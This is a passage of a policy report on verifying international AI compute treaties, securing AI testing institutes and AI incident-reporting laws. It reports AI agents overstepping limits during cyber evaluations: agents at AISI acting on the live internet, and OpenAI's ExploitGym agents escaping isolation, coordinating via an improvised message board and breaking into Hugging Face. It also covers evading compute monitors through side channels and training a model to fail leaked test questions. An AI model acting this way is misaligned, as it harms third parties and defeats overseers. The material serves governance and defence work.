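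All of this fails if someone runs an extra cable around the tap. Guards and cameras therefore have to watch who enters, what they touch and how the cables run, while sensors monitor for suspicious radio signals and sounds. Cankaya doesn't expect seals or tamper-proof boxes to replace guards in the foreseeable future.

Some leakage will remain. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates, after three weeks of research, that parts costing less than 1% of the monitored cluster's price could limit hidden signals to a few kilobits per second in a guarded building. At 5 kilobits per second, smuggling out 2 terabytes of weights would take about 100 years, but that rate would still allow 54 megabytes a day, or roughly 13 million tokens of text, which is enough for a small covert project. In the sealed room, where the verifier's machines handle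 the prover's secrets, even a few leaked bits could matter. That room might hold only three racks, so it is easier to guard closely.

### Repeating a calculation exactly

The computers in the sealed room need to reproduce the original answer. This is difficult because computers round off after each step, so the order of the steps affects the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) gives 1. An AI chip may add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is processing.

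If auditors accept approximate matches, a cheat can hide information in the permitted differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* found that widely used software for running models gives repeatable results if auditors have the right information and the software avoids certain operations whose order is unpredictable. The party being audited has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, the way it divided the work among chips and the number of requests processed together. Only this last number changes while the model is running. Cankaya has demonstrated exact repetition on a model with 4 billion weights, using software that simulates the original chip's rounding.

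Each side can also do the repeat run on powerful AI chips that it doesn't trust. A small trusted computer sends these chips the question but not the recorded answer, so a sabotaged chip can't copy that answer. The trusted computer then compares the chips' answer with the recorded one.

A competing design allows for some answers that don't match exactly. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how well a lawful calculation predicts each token that leaves the data centre. The better the prediction, the less room there is in the output for a hidden message. The calculation doesn't have to be reproduced as exactly, but the verifier has to decide how much unexplained information to tolerate.

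### When a small chance of detection is enough

A data centre with so many taps, links and computers offers many places to attack. Cankaya does not claim that every attack would fail, but argues that a treaty member wants to cheat undetected and so needs every part of the deception to work every time.

Cryptographers call such a cheat a *covert adversary*. In the model that Cankaya takes from Aumann and Lindell, cheating doesn't pay if

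p × C > G

where p is the chance of detection, C is the cost of being caught and G is the expected gain. If being caught would cost a country ten times what it hoped to gain, any chance of detection above 10% should deter it. The verifier can add independent checks until p is high enough, even if none of them is very reliable alone.

Random sampling is a cheap way to raise p. Suppose the verifier checks a share s of all workloads and the prover commits k violations. The chance of catching at least one is

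1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If a verifier samples 0.1% of workloads and there are 5,000 violations, its chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. It would expect to find about five.

| Share of workloads sampled | 100 violations | 1,000 violations | 5,000 violations | 30,000 violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
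| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 39% | 95% |

Sampling is good at detecting large-scale cheating, such as secretly using a tenth of a country's chips. But it is likely to miss a few dozen requests, which might be all a government needs for some banned uses.

The amount of checking needed depends on whether the treaty limits the share of workloads that break the rules or the number. Cankaya calculates that if 3,000 checks find no violations, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of workloads broke the rules, however many workloads there are. But in Cankaya's example of a country with 200,000 AI chips handling 17 billion requests a day, 0.1% is 17 million requests. To have a 99.3% chance of catching at least one of 5,000 violations in a day, the verifier would have to repeat 17 million requests. That would occupy about 200 chips if the repeat runs were as efficient as the originals,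 or 2,000 if they were ten times slower.

The formula also assumes that the check recognises every violation it samples. This is a reasonable assumption when the violation is running an unapproved model, because the repeated answer won't match the original. Recognising a banned use takes judgement, which Cankaya would leave to AI programs that read the text inside the sealed room. If these programs recognised only half of the violations they read, the chance of catching at least one of 5,000 would fall to about 92%. It would be 39% if they recognised a tenth.

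Zero-knowledge proofs that the prover ran the declared model could eventually replace the verifier's machines in the sealed room, but they are still slow to produce. According to Cankaya, the zkLLM system needs about 803 seconds on one chip to prove one forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights. A hundred chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, which would give the verifier only a 0.3% chance of catching at least one of 5,000 violations among 17 billion requests. If the prover committed 5,000 violations every day for a year, that chance would rise to about 70%.

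### Open defiance and convenient faults

Taps and audits, like tamper-evident seals, cannot deter a government that leaves the treaty openly. Such a government can expel the guards and disconnect the taps. The verifier will notice at once that the hashes have stopped arriving, but the chips will keep working. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues compare several ways of checking a treaty and suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do. This settles who is to blame, but the government can still continue training.

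Other governments could have only about two weeks to agree on a response. That is how long 200,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, would take to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations at 40% of top speed. If the prover expects the finished model to be worth more than any punishment (G > C), even certain detection won't deter it. The locks and self-destructing enclosures proposed under flexHEG address this case, but they bring the problems of stolen signing keys.

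A government that wants to stay in the treaty can instead blame a mismatch between two hashes on a technical fault. The mismatch does not reveal whether the cause was a covert training run, a bug in the audit software or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. If the government expects such excuses to work, the risk of being caught deters it less.

The number of checks makes this worse. If one in a million repeat runs failed for technical reasons, 17 million checks a day would produce about 17 unexplained failures, and that number would normally vary by about four from day to day. A cheat who committed 5,000 violations in one day would add about five failures. The checks would have a 99.3% chance of flagging at least one of those violations, but the verifier could easily mistake the extra failures for ordinary variation.

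Treating every failure as a violation would be no better, because the treaty would soon collapse under false accusations. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war to show the danger of acting on ambiguous evidence. The draft calls for a long test period to learn which faults are normal, and for an agreed procedure that reveals more information in stages until both sides can tell error from malice. It leaves the design of that procedure to others. Repeating the failed calculation several times would be a sensible first stage, since a random hardware error should disappear while a false record should fail every time.

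The verifier can also abuse faults, by deliberately making its computer give a wrong verdict. The resulting disagreement reveals one bit of information about the prover's data to the verifier. Ten such faults a day could leak a 256-bit encryption key in under a month. Cankaya therefore suggests a limit on faults, beyond which the prover can demand an investigation.

### What has to stay secure

The system has no single digital device that both governments must trust, but it still depends on some things being sound.

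Verification depends on the hash function. If a prover could construct two sets of traffic with the same hash, it could do banned work and later present the innocent set. The same method would work in every data centre covered by the treaty, and the records would not reveal it. The warnings of December 2026 concerned other kinds of cryptography, mainly public-key schemes. Even so, recording two hashes of different designs would take little extra effort, and a cheat would then need two sets of traffic that match under both.

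Each government also needs at least one computer of its own that the other cannot corrupt. Since all the machines must agree, a cheating prover has to corrupt both the verifier's computer and the third party's. It also has to make them produce a believable verdict, because simply crashing them would attract attention. But the prover can buy similar equipment and practise attacking it in secret for years, and machines that share code or components may share a flaw. Cankaya proposes that each side distrust any chip made outside its own country. The United States and China could probably meet that standard for simple processors, but many other countries have no suitable factories.

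Guards and inspectors have to be honest, or at least hard to bribe all at once, because a bribed team could let a technician replace a tap or add a cable. The rest of the system would then accurately record the wrong traffic. Cankaya suggests using teams of people from varied backgrounds who watch one another.

Finally, taps cover only the data centres that inspectors know about, so finding secret ones depends on chip tracking, whistleblowers and spies. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* notes that intelligence agencies have historically estimated rivals' hidden military assets with a median error of about 15%. According to the essay, chips should be easier to count than missiles, but it would still be hard to tell whether China had moved 5% of its computing power to secret sites. For a country with 200,000 AI chips, 5% would be 10,000, enough for a training run of 10²⁵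 operations in about a month.

### What exists and what is still on paper

Most of the individual parts have some precedent, but nobody has shown that the full system can resist a skilled attacker.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial devices, including 60 at the Frankfurt stock exchange | A tap that hashes AI traffic at full speed using simple fixed circuits |
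| Filters for messages hidden in packet headers and timing | A prototype from Rice University on a programmable switch | A version with no programmable parts |
| Exact repetition | A demonstration on a model with 4 billion weights | A fast version for leading models |
| Sealed audit room | Aircraft and spacecraft computers that compare results before acting | A complete room tested against state-level attackers |
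| Checks on what a chip's memory holds | Early experiments with filling and wiping memory | A network probe that can tell one server's memory from another's |

A gateway device would combine the taps and filters. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration version in a few months. The hardware engineering firm Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that combines taps with repeat calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

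Memory checks would add evidence that doesn't come from the taps. The verifier asks for random pieces of data that a chip is supposed to be holding and measures how quickly the answer comes, because reading local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. The verifier could also fill all of a pod's working memory with random data, which would wipe any model hidden there. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes, during which the pod could do no useful work.

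A pilot is useful only if it is precise enough. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that slowing training substantially with current methods would require accounting for more than 95% of all computation, wiping memory every few minutes, or leaving less than 0.01% of output capacity available for hidden messages. Prototypes at the time left about 1%, a hundred times too much. The author first called it an open question whether quick checks were feasible, then added a note saying that they probably were and that some prototypes should follow within months.

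### Chips, taps and sensors compared

Cankaya's taps monitor the entrance to a group of chips. Baker and colleagues also consider monitoring at other points. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check a treaty on its own. Three are technical, and the other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence.

| Technical layer | What it measures | Main advantage | Main problem |
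|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code and data that each chip uses | The smallest margin of error | Flaws in the hardware can be impossible to repair |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips or servers | Engineers can add some versions to existing data centres | Seeing all traffic would require redesigned connections |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Engineers can add them to existing chips | The readings are imprecise and must be combined with repeat runs |

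The main argument for separate devices is security. Chipmakers have commercial reasons to put speed before security, and if a treaty relied on a flawed chip, governments might have to replace every copy. Baker and colleagues assume $30,000 per chip, so replacing 4 million chips would cost $120 billion. A separate device can be slower and simpler, and its makers can design it for security alone. But fitting every AI chip with a tap or sensor would still require producing and installing millions of devices.

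Analog sensors, such as an outside power meter, don't depend on the prover's software. The verifier compares the measured energy with what the declared work should have needed and looks for a surplus. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) shows that this leaves room for covert computing even if the meter is tamper-proof and the declared work really took place. The prover still controls the clock speeds, the number formats and the power that idle machines use, all of which affect how much computing a given amount of energy can support. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested the idea on real hardware, using measurements of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200.

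A meter can't confirm that the declared work happened, so it must be combined with the same repeat calculations as Cankaya's design. The tap and sensor layers would share a weak point if both relied on one audit room. Baker and colleagues conclude that it will probably remain possible to get around the technical layers until research progresses substantially. They limit their analysis to projects using thousands of chips for several months, so that rules on the largest AI projects need not intrude on smaller ones. Even for those large projects, they expect taps and sensors to suit only treaties that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

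### How long it would take

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how soon various verification measures could be ready. The estimates are rough and two years old, but they show how inspectors' access can make up for immature technology.

| Measure | Estimated lead time | What the prover has to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in person | Under 1 year | Inspectors in its data centres |
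| Slow connections between groups of chips | Under 1 year | Inspectors and cameras, but no access to code |
| Repeating samples of declared training runs | 1–5 years | Use of its training records in a data centre that both sides trust |
| flexHEG devices | 2–5 years | Access to its chips to fit the devices |

Slow connections are the most useful of the early measures. A group of 128 chips could have fast links within the group but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry text for millions of users, but not the huge updates that chips normally exchange during a large training run. Inspectors can check the cables without seeing any code, and the limit doesn't depend on a secret key. However, it might also block lawful services that produce images or video, and new training methods may need less communication. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could instead read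 the code that the chips are running. This needs little new technology, but few governments would agree to it.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 paper by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reached a more optimistic conclusion. It found that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could within a few years if they made a serious effort. It estimated that separate monitoring devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install, while new features inside AI chips would take years to reach enough of the world's supply. These estimates rest on pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

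Harack and colleagues outline two schemes, one using the confidential computing features already in some AI chips and the other using network devices that record hashes, much like Cankaya's taps. The first has looked weaker since the TEE.fail attack became public, three months after the report. Both schemes send the evidence to a neutral data centre that the two sides build and guard together. A single neutral site would be easier to protect than an audit room in every data centre, but the prover would have to send its most sensitive data there. Cankaya keeps the audit in the prover's building so that no copies of this data leave, even encrypted ones.

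These lead times exclude the years that negotiators might need to agree on guards, fault limits and a neutral site. Governments could start by counting chips, slowing the links between groups and posting guards, since these measures need the least trust in computers. At the same time, they could install taps that record hashes before the audit rooms are ready, because the verifier can challenge old records later. The prover would have to store the traffic until then, and a cheat would have to decide whether to break the rules without knowing how good the eventual checks would be.

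## Regulators and testing institutes as targets

The bodies that already oversee AI collect sensitive information from several developers and keep it on their own computers, so a break-in at one of these bodies could expose several companies at once. Those companies might then share less, as some large American banks did after hackers broke into their regulator.

### What the overseers hold

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to test leading models, usually before release. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) explains that the institute tests models with some safety filters off and open internet access, to find out whether people could use them for cyberattacks. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's early tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI therefore knows what some unreleased models can do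 and may know of weaknesses that their developers have yet to fix. It has no legal power to demand access and relies on developers' goodwill.

The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models. To study those risks, the institute would probably need access to internal models and working practices, which are more sensitive than a finished model a few weeks before launch.

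AISI's American counterpart, part of the standards institute NIST, recently changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that the centre would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. According to The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers can supply models with reduced safeguards.

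The American centre also works with unpublished test questions. It helped Scale AI develop DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale kept the questions away from models because models learn the answers to widely available tests. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes a separate NIST platform that also grades models on data it does not share elsewhere.

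The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three. It can obtain models and source code on request, and it receives reports of serious incidents. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice also send it reports on their leading models' risks and safeguards, including security measures.

Private evaluators get access through contracts with developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose.

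Much about the American system is secret. In early August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, but did not disclose the document, the metrics or the start date, according to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge what CAISSI holds or how well CAISSI protects it.

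An evaluator can test a closed model without a copy of the weights by sending requests to the developer's servers. This makes the key that identifies the evaluator worth stealing. The contractors who accessed Mythos Preview without its biology filters did so with a misused key. A thief with an institute's key might get similar access until the developer noticed and cancelled the key.

### Twenty months in a bank regulator's email

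The closest precedent is a break-in at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks. Finextra reports that hackers entered its email system in June 2023 and accessed more than 150,000 messages. According to PYMNTS's *OCC Hack Prompts Information Sharing Limits From Big Banks*, the hackers got into more than 100 accounts. The messages may have included banks' assessments of their own vulnerabilities and the contents of National Security Letters, which often concern terrorism and espionage investigations.

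The OCC (2025) learned on 11 February 2025, about 20 months after the break-in, that an administrator's account was interacting strangely with staff mailboxes. MPA's *Major banks restrict data sharing after OCC cyber breach* credits Microsoft with the discovery. The OCC issued a public notice on 26 February but took nearly two months to understand the full extent of the breach, according to Sagalow (2025).

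JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon then stopped sharing information with the OCC electronically because they were worried about the security of their own networks, according to Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025) in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*. Bursztynsky reported in *Major U.S. banks pause data sharing with this federal bureau* that Bank of America was moving to channels it considered more secure.

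Banks overseen by the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) can change how they send it information, but they cannot legally refuse its supervision. An AI developer that lost confidence in the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could stop sharing information, since both depend on voluntary agreements.

### Company news, chemical plants and weapons inspectors

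In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the system through which American companies file announcements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They exploited a flaw in the part that handles test filings, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Clayton (2019), then the SEC's chairman, said that some of these test filings contained real earnings news that companies had not yet published. The SEC alleged in its complaint that traders traded on the stolen news before at least 157 announcements and made at least $4.1 million.

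The SEC detected the intrusion in 2016 but did not discover the possible insider trading until August 2017. It told the public the following month, as Fortune (2017) reported. An AI institute could similarly notice a break-in without realising which developer's secrets the intruder had taken or what someone had done with them.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises other American organisations on security, ran a database of chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. An intruder got into it between 23 and 26 January 2024. After the press reported an attack on CISA in March, the agency acknowledged taking two systems offline, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. CISA (2024) wrote to the affected plants on 20 June, almost five months after the intrusion. The agency had found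 no evidence that anyone had copied the data, but could not rule out that the intruder had seen it.

The programme behind the database had expired in July 2023, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA Warns Chemical Facilities of Data Theft*. CISA was still holding the plants' plans six months after its mandate lapsed. A voluntary AI testing programme could end just as abruptly, so its agreements should state what happens to the data if it does.

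In April 2018 four Russian military intelligence officers set up specialised equipment near the offices of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate in The Hague, and prepared to hack into its networks, according to ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018). Dutch military intelligence was already watching them and stopped the operation on 13 April.

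The OPCW was investigating the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England at the time of the attempted cyber attack. Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'* reports that Dutch officials did not know whether the two were connected. The case is still the best guide to what an AI treaty inspectorate should expect, because a state under investigation has a strong reason to find out what the inspectors know. Dutch intelligence stopped the attack on the OPCW, and an AI inspectorate would need a host country that could protect it equally well.

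Attackers have also broken into organisations that house AI overseers. On 19 March 2026 they used a compromised security scanning tool to steal a key to the European Commission's cloud accounts, according to BeyondMachines (2026). The Commission noticed five days later. Paganini (2026) reports that the breach exposed data from at least 30 EU bodies. The accounts hosted public websites, and the Commission said its internal systems were not affected. In the United States, Storm-0558 read the email of several officials in 2023, including the Commerce Secretary, whose department houses CAISI.

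### When the model under test is the intruder

AISI has had its own incident, caused by the software it was testing. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cyber evaluation. AISI had set AI agents a hacking challenge and run it 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

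The incident shows that institutes have to treat the models they test as possible security threats, although AISI did not report it as a theft of its secrets. An agent that can send data to the outside world could in principle leak test questions or another developer's results, if it can reach them. Institutes should therefore keep those files on separate systems.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it tightened agents' internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered their design, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI was ready to resume most of its evaluation work around the start of October. Improving security therefore interrupted its most important tests for nearly two months, but did not make the institute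 less independent.

### Theft, forgery, leaked questions and silence

A stolen list of ways around a model's safeguards is dangerous until the developer fixes those weaknesses. A spy can also use capability results to decide which unreleased model is worth stealing, and a security plan to help steal it.

Altering test results could do more harm than stealing them, because a government might rely on a false finding that a model was safe. The public accounts of the cases above describe attackers reading or copying data, not changing it, so there is little direct experience of tampering. A developer could compare the official results with its own, but it would have little reason to report an error in its favour. Sending a hash of the results to a second institute would make later changes detectable, but that institute would have to repeat some of the tests to catch results that were false from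 the start.

Leaked questions make a test less informative even if all the records are genuine. Suppose a model can answer 67% of the questions in a 600-question test of dangerous knowledge, which is about what the best models score on DualChem. Its developer obtains some of the questions and trains the model to fail them. If the model answers the rest as before, a leak of about 152 questions would lower its score to 50%. The model would be just as dangerous as before, because it could still answer similar questions worded differently.

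An institute can look for such leaks by keeping half its questions in reserve and later comparing a model's scores on the two halves. With 300 questions in each half, chance alone will often produce a gap of several percentage points, so only a gap above about 8 points would be strong evidence of a leak. The developer in the example could train its model to fail up to about 35 leaked questions in the used half without causing a gap that large. The comparison also uses up the reserved half, so the institute has to keep writing new questions.

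The hardest harm to repair is developers no longer sharing information, and this can have causes other than a break-in. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure first. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. The White House reversed its request after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. While the request was in effect, AISI could not check new models before release, so a dangerous error in the American tests was less likely to be found.

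### What safer testing costs in independence

When an institute tests a model, the developer wants to keep the weights secret and the institute wants to keep its test questions secret. Whoever owns the computer that runs the test can potentially see both. The developer can record the questions if the model runs on its servers, while the institute has to hold a copy of the weights if the model runs on the institute's servers.

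| Remedy | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on the developer's premises | Weights and unreleased models | The developer controls the machines, can see the questions and could substitute a different model |
| Collecting less | Security plans and trade secrets | The evaluator has to trust the developer's summaries |
| Deleting sooner | Old results and reports | Nobody can recheck them after a later incident |
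| Classified networks | Questions and results | Few outsiders can check the work, and the government decides what to publish |

Testing on the developer's premises may be becoming more common. Linford (2026), in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*, notes that outside evaluators are moving inside OpenAI. On-site testing keeps sensitive data in fewer places, but an evaluator who uses the company's building, accounts and computers can see only what those computers show. Methods developed for weapons inspection would help, especially letting the evaluator bring a trusted computer and choose some tests at the last moment.

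Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to request only the data that is strictly necessary, protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion reduces what an intruder finds on arrival, but the intruder can still read whatever comes in afterwards. An intruder who stayed for 20 months, as at the OCC, could read 80 months of email if the agency kept a five-year archive, and still 23 months if staff deleted everything after three months.

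Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the American centre will use classified environments for its tests. Classified networks are harder to reach from the internet, but a network with no outside connection cannot send requests to a developer's servers, so the developer might have to install its model weights on that network. The developer would then be unable to see the test questions, but there would be another copy of the weights for a spy to steal.

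Secrecy also makes political pressure harder to see. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at CAISSI, nominally an independent part of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Outsiders would struggle to tell if the White House influenced CAISSI's findings, because neither the testing framework nor CAISSI's recent research is public. Sharing findings with that office would also increase the number of people and computers that have to be secure.

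An institute could avoid some of these problems by handling each kind of material differently. It could leave the weights with the developer and read security plans at the developer's offices without taking copies. It could store unused questions offline and publish its methods and overall results. Each test would still reveal questions to the developer, so the institute would need a large supply of them and should treat any question it has used as public.

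### Are developers the larger targets?

There is a good argument that overseers add little risk, because developers have far more to steal. A developer holds the weights, the training methods and its own test results, and it employs many more people whom a spy could bribe or deceive. An attacker who can break into the developer does not need to steal a partial account from its regulator.

The argument is strongest for weights, which an institute usually doesn't need to hold, and weaker for information that an overseer gathers from several companies. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance per year of losing their security plans, and a regulator that holds all five plans has a 2% chance of losing them. The expected number of plans stolen each year is 0.5 from the developers and 0.1 from the regulator, so the regulator adds a fifth to the risk. If the developers improve their security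 until their chance is also 2%, the regulator will account for half of the remaining risk. A regulator that requires better security from developers therefore has to improve its own at the same pace.

The argument also doesn't apply to secret test questions, which the developers are not supposed to have. A developer with a bad result to hide has more reason to steal them than a foreign spy does, and it needs only a careless contractor or a friendly employee at the institute. It may have no more resources than an OC3 operation in RAND's scheme. Even a small institute that could not keep out a determined state can realistically aim to defend against it.

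## Incident reporting and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

A regulator can't act on an incident that nobody reports, even if its own security is perfect. Reporting laws rely mostly on AI developers, who have to notice that something has gone wrong, recognise their own model's part in it and tell the authorities. The biggest test so far came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack with its own agents. According to a state official, California's reporting law did not cover the incident.

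### What the laws require

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" involving their largest models to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, if this results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
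- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it

A developer could lose a model's weights to a foreign spy and not have to report it to the state, as long as nobody was hurt. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments narrowed some categories of reportable incidents to those that actually cause harm.

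The developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Suppose a thief copies a model in April and someone uses the copy to injure people in November. The 15 days would start only when the developer discovered that the theft had led to the injuries. That connection could be hard to establish, because the copy would be running on somebody else's computers.

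New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer that takes longer to make that determination therefore has more time to report. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. California requires the same four items. Illinois has also passed a law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's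 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act's code of practice adds deadlines for these reports. Following the code is one optional way to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) counts theft of a model's weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is injured. ALLAI (2025) points out that a reasonable suspicion that a model caused the harm can be enough to require a report. The law firm Latham & Watkins, however, considers the reporting criteria unclear.

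| Rule | Status in December 2026 | When the clock starts | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Optional way to comply with a law in force | The developer learns of its model's involvement | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

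All these deadlines depend on what the developer knows. If an intruder copies the weights and nobody notices, the clock never starts.

### From a break-in to a report

Before a report reaches the authorities, someone has to detect the compromise, recognise that an AI system was involved and trace it to a responsible party, which then has to report it. Suppose 100 such compromises happen in a year. Victims or developers detect 50% of them. Investigators recognise the AI system and trace it to its developer in 40% of those cases, and the developers report 80% of the incidents traced to them. The number of reports is

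100 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 16

If every developer reported every incident traced to it, the total would rise only to 20. Doubling the rate of detection or of tracing would raise it to 32. Fines for failing to report would therefore raise the total less than better monitoring would, unless the fines also push companies to monitor more closely.

Some well-documented break-ins show how long detection can take:

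| Break-in | Time before anyone noticed | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | About a month | Its own staff, although a user in Iran exposed the most harmful certificate almost six weeks later |
| Microsoft email, 2023 | Several weeks | A customer, the US State Department |
| US bank regulator's email, 2023–2025 | About 20 months | Reportedly Microsoft |
| Contractors' access to Mythos Preview, 2026 | Several weeks | An outsider, who tipped off Anthropic |
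| European Commission cloud accounts, 2026 | Five days | The Commission |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Five days at most | Hugging Face |

Outsiders found the intrusion first in three of these six cases. The list leaves out every intrusion that nobody has found or made public, so it is not a representative sample. RAND found that most long-running intrusions of the kind typical of states last for years, which suggests that the missing cases are worse. Reporting deadlines matter little when detection is this slow. At the bank regulator, a three-day deadline instead of a 15-day one would have cut 12 days from a delay of about 600.

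Identifying the AI system is a separate problem, because the victim sees the commands arriving on its servers but not the model that wrote them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company based this conclusion on more than 17,000 recorded events, but still did not know which model was responsible. The attacker might have bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used an open-weight one. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would have no logs to search.

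### Who noticed what in July 2026

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and separate from one another. OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had warnings weeks before the break-in. Around 26 May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. More signs followed:

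| Date | What the companies noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert showed scanning inside OpenAI's research network | OpenAI staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of a server that supplied software packages | OpenAI took the server offline, told its maker about the flaw the next day and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
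| By 16 July | Hugging Face had found an intrusion, which OpenAI later dated to 11–13 July | Hugging Face removed the intruder, told law enforcement and published an account |
| 17 July | OpenAI had learned of Hugging Face's announcement | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
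| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies linked their investigations |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly |

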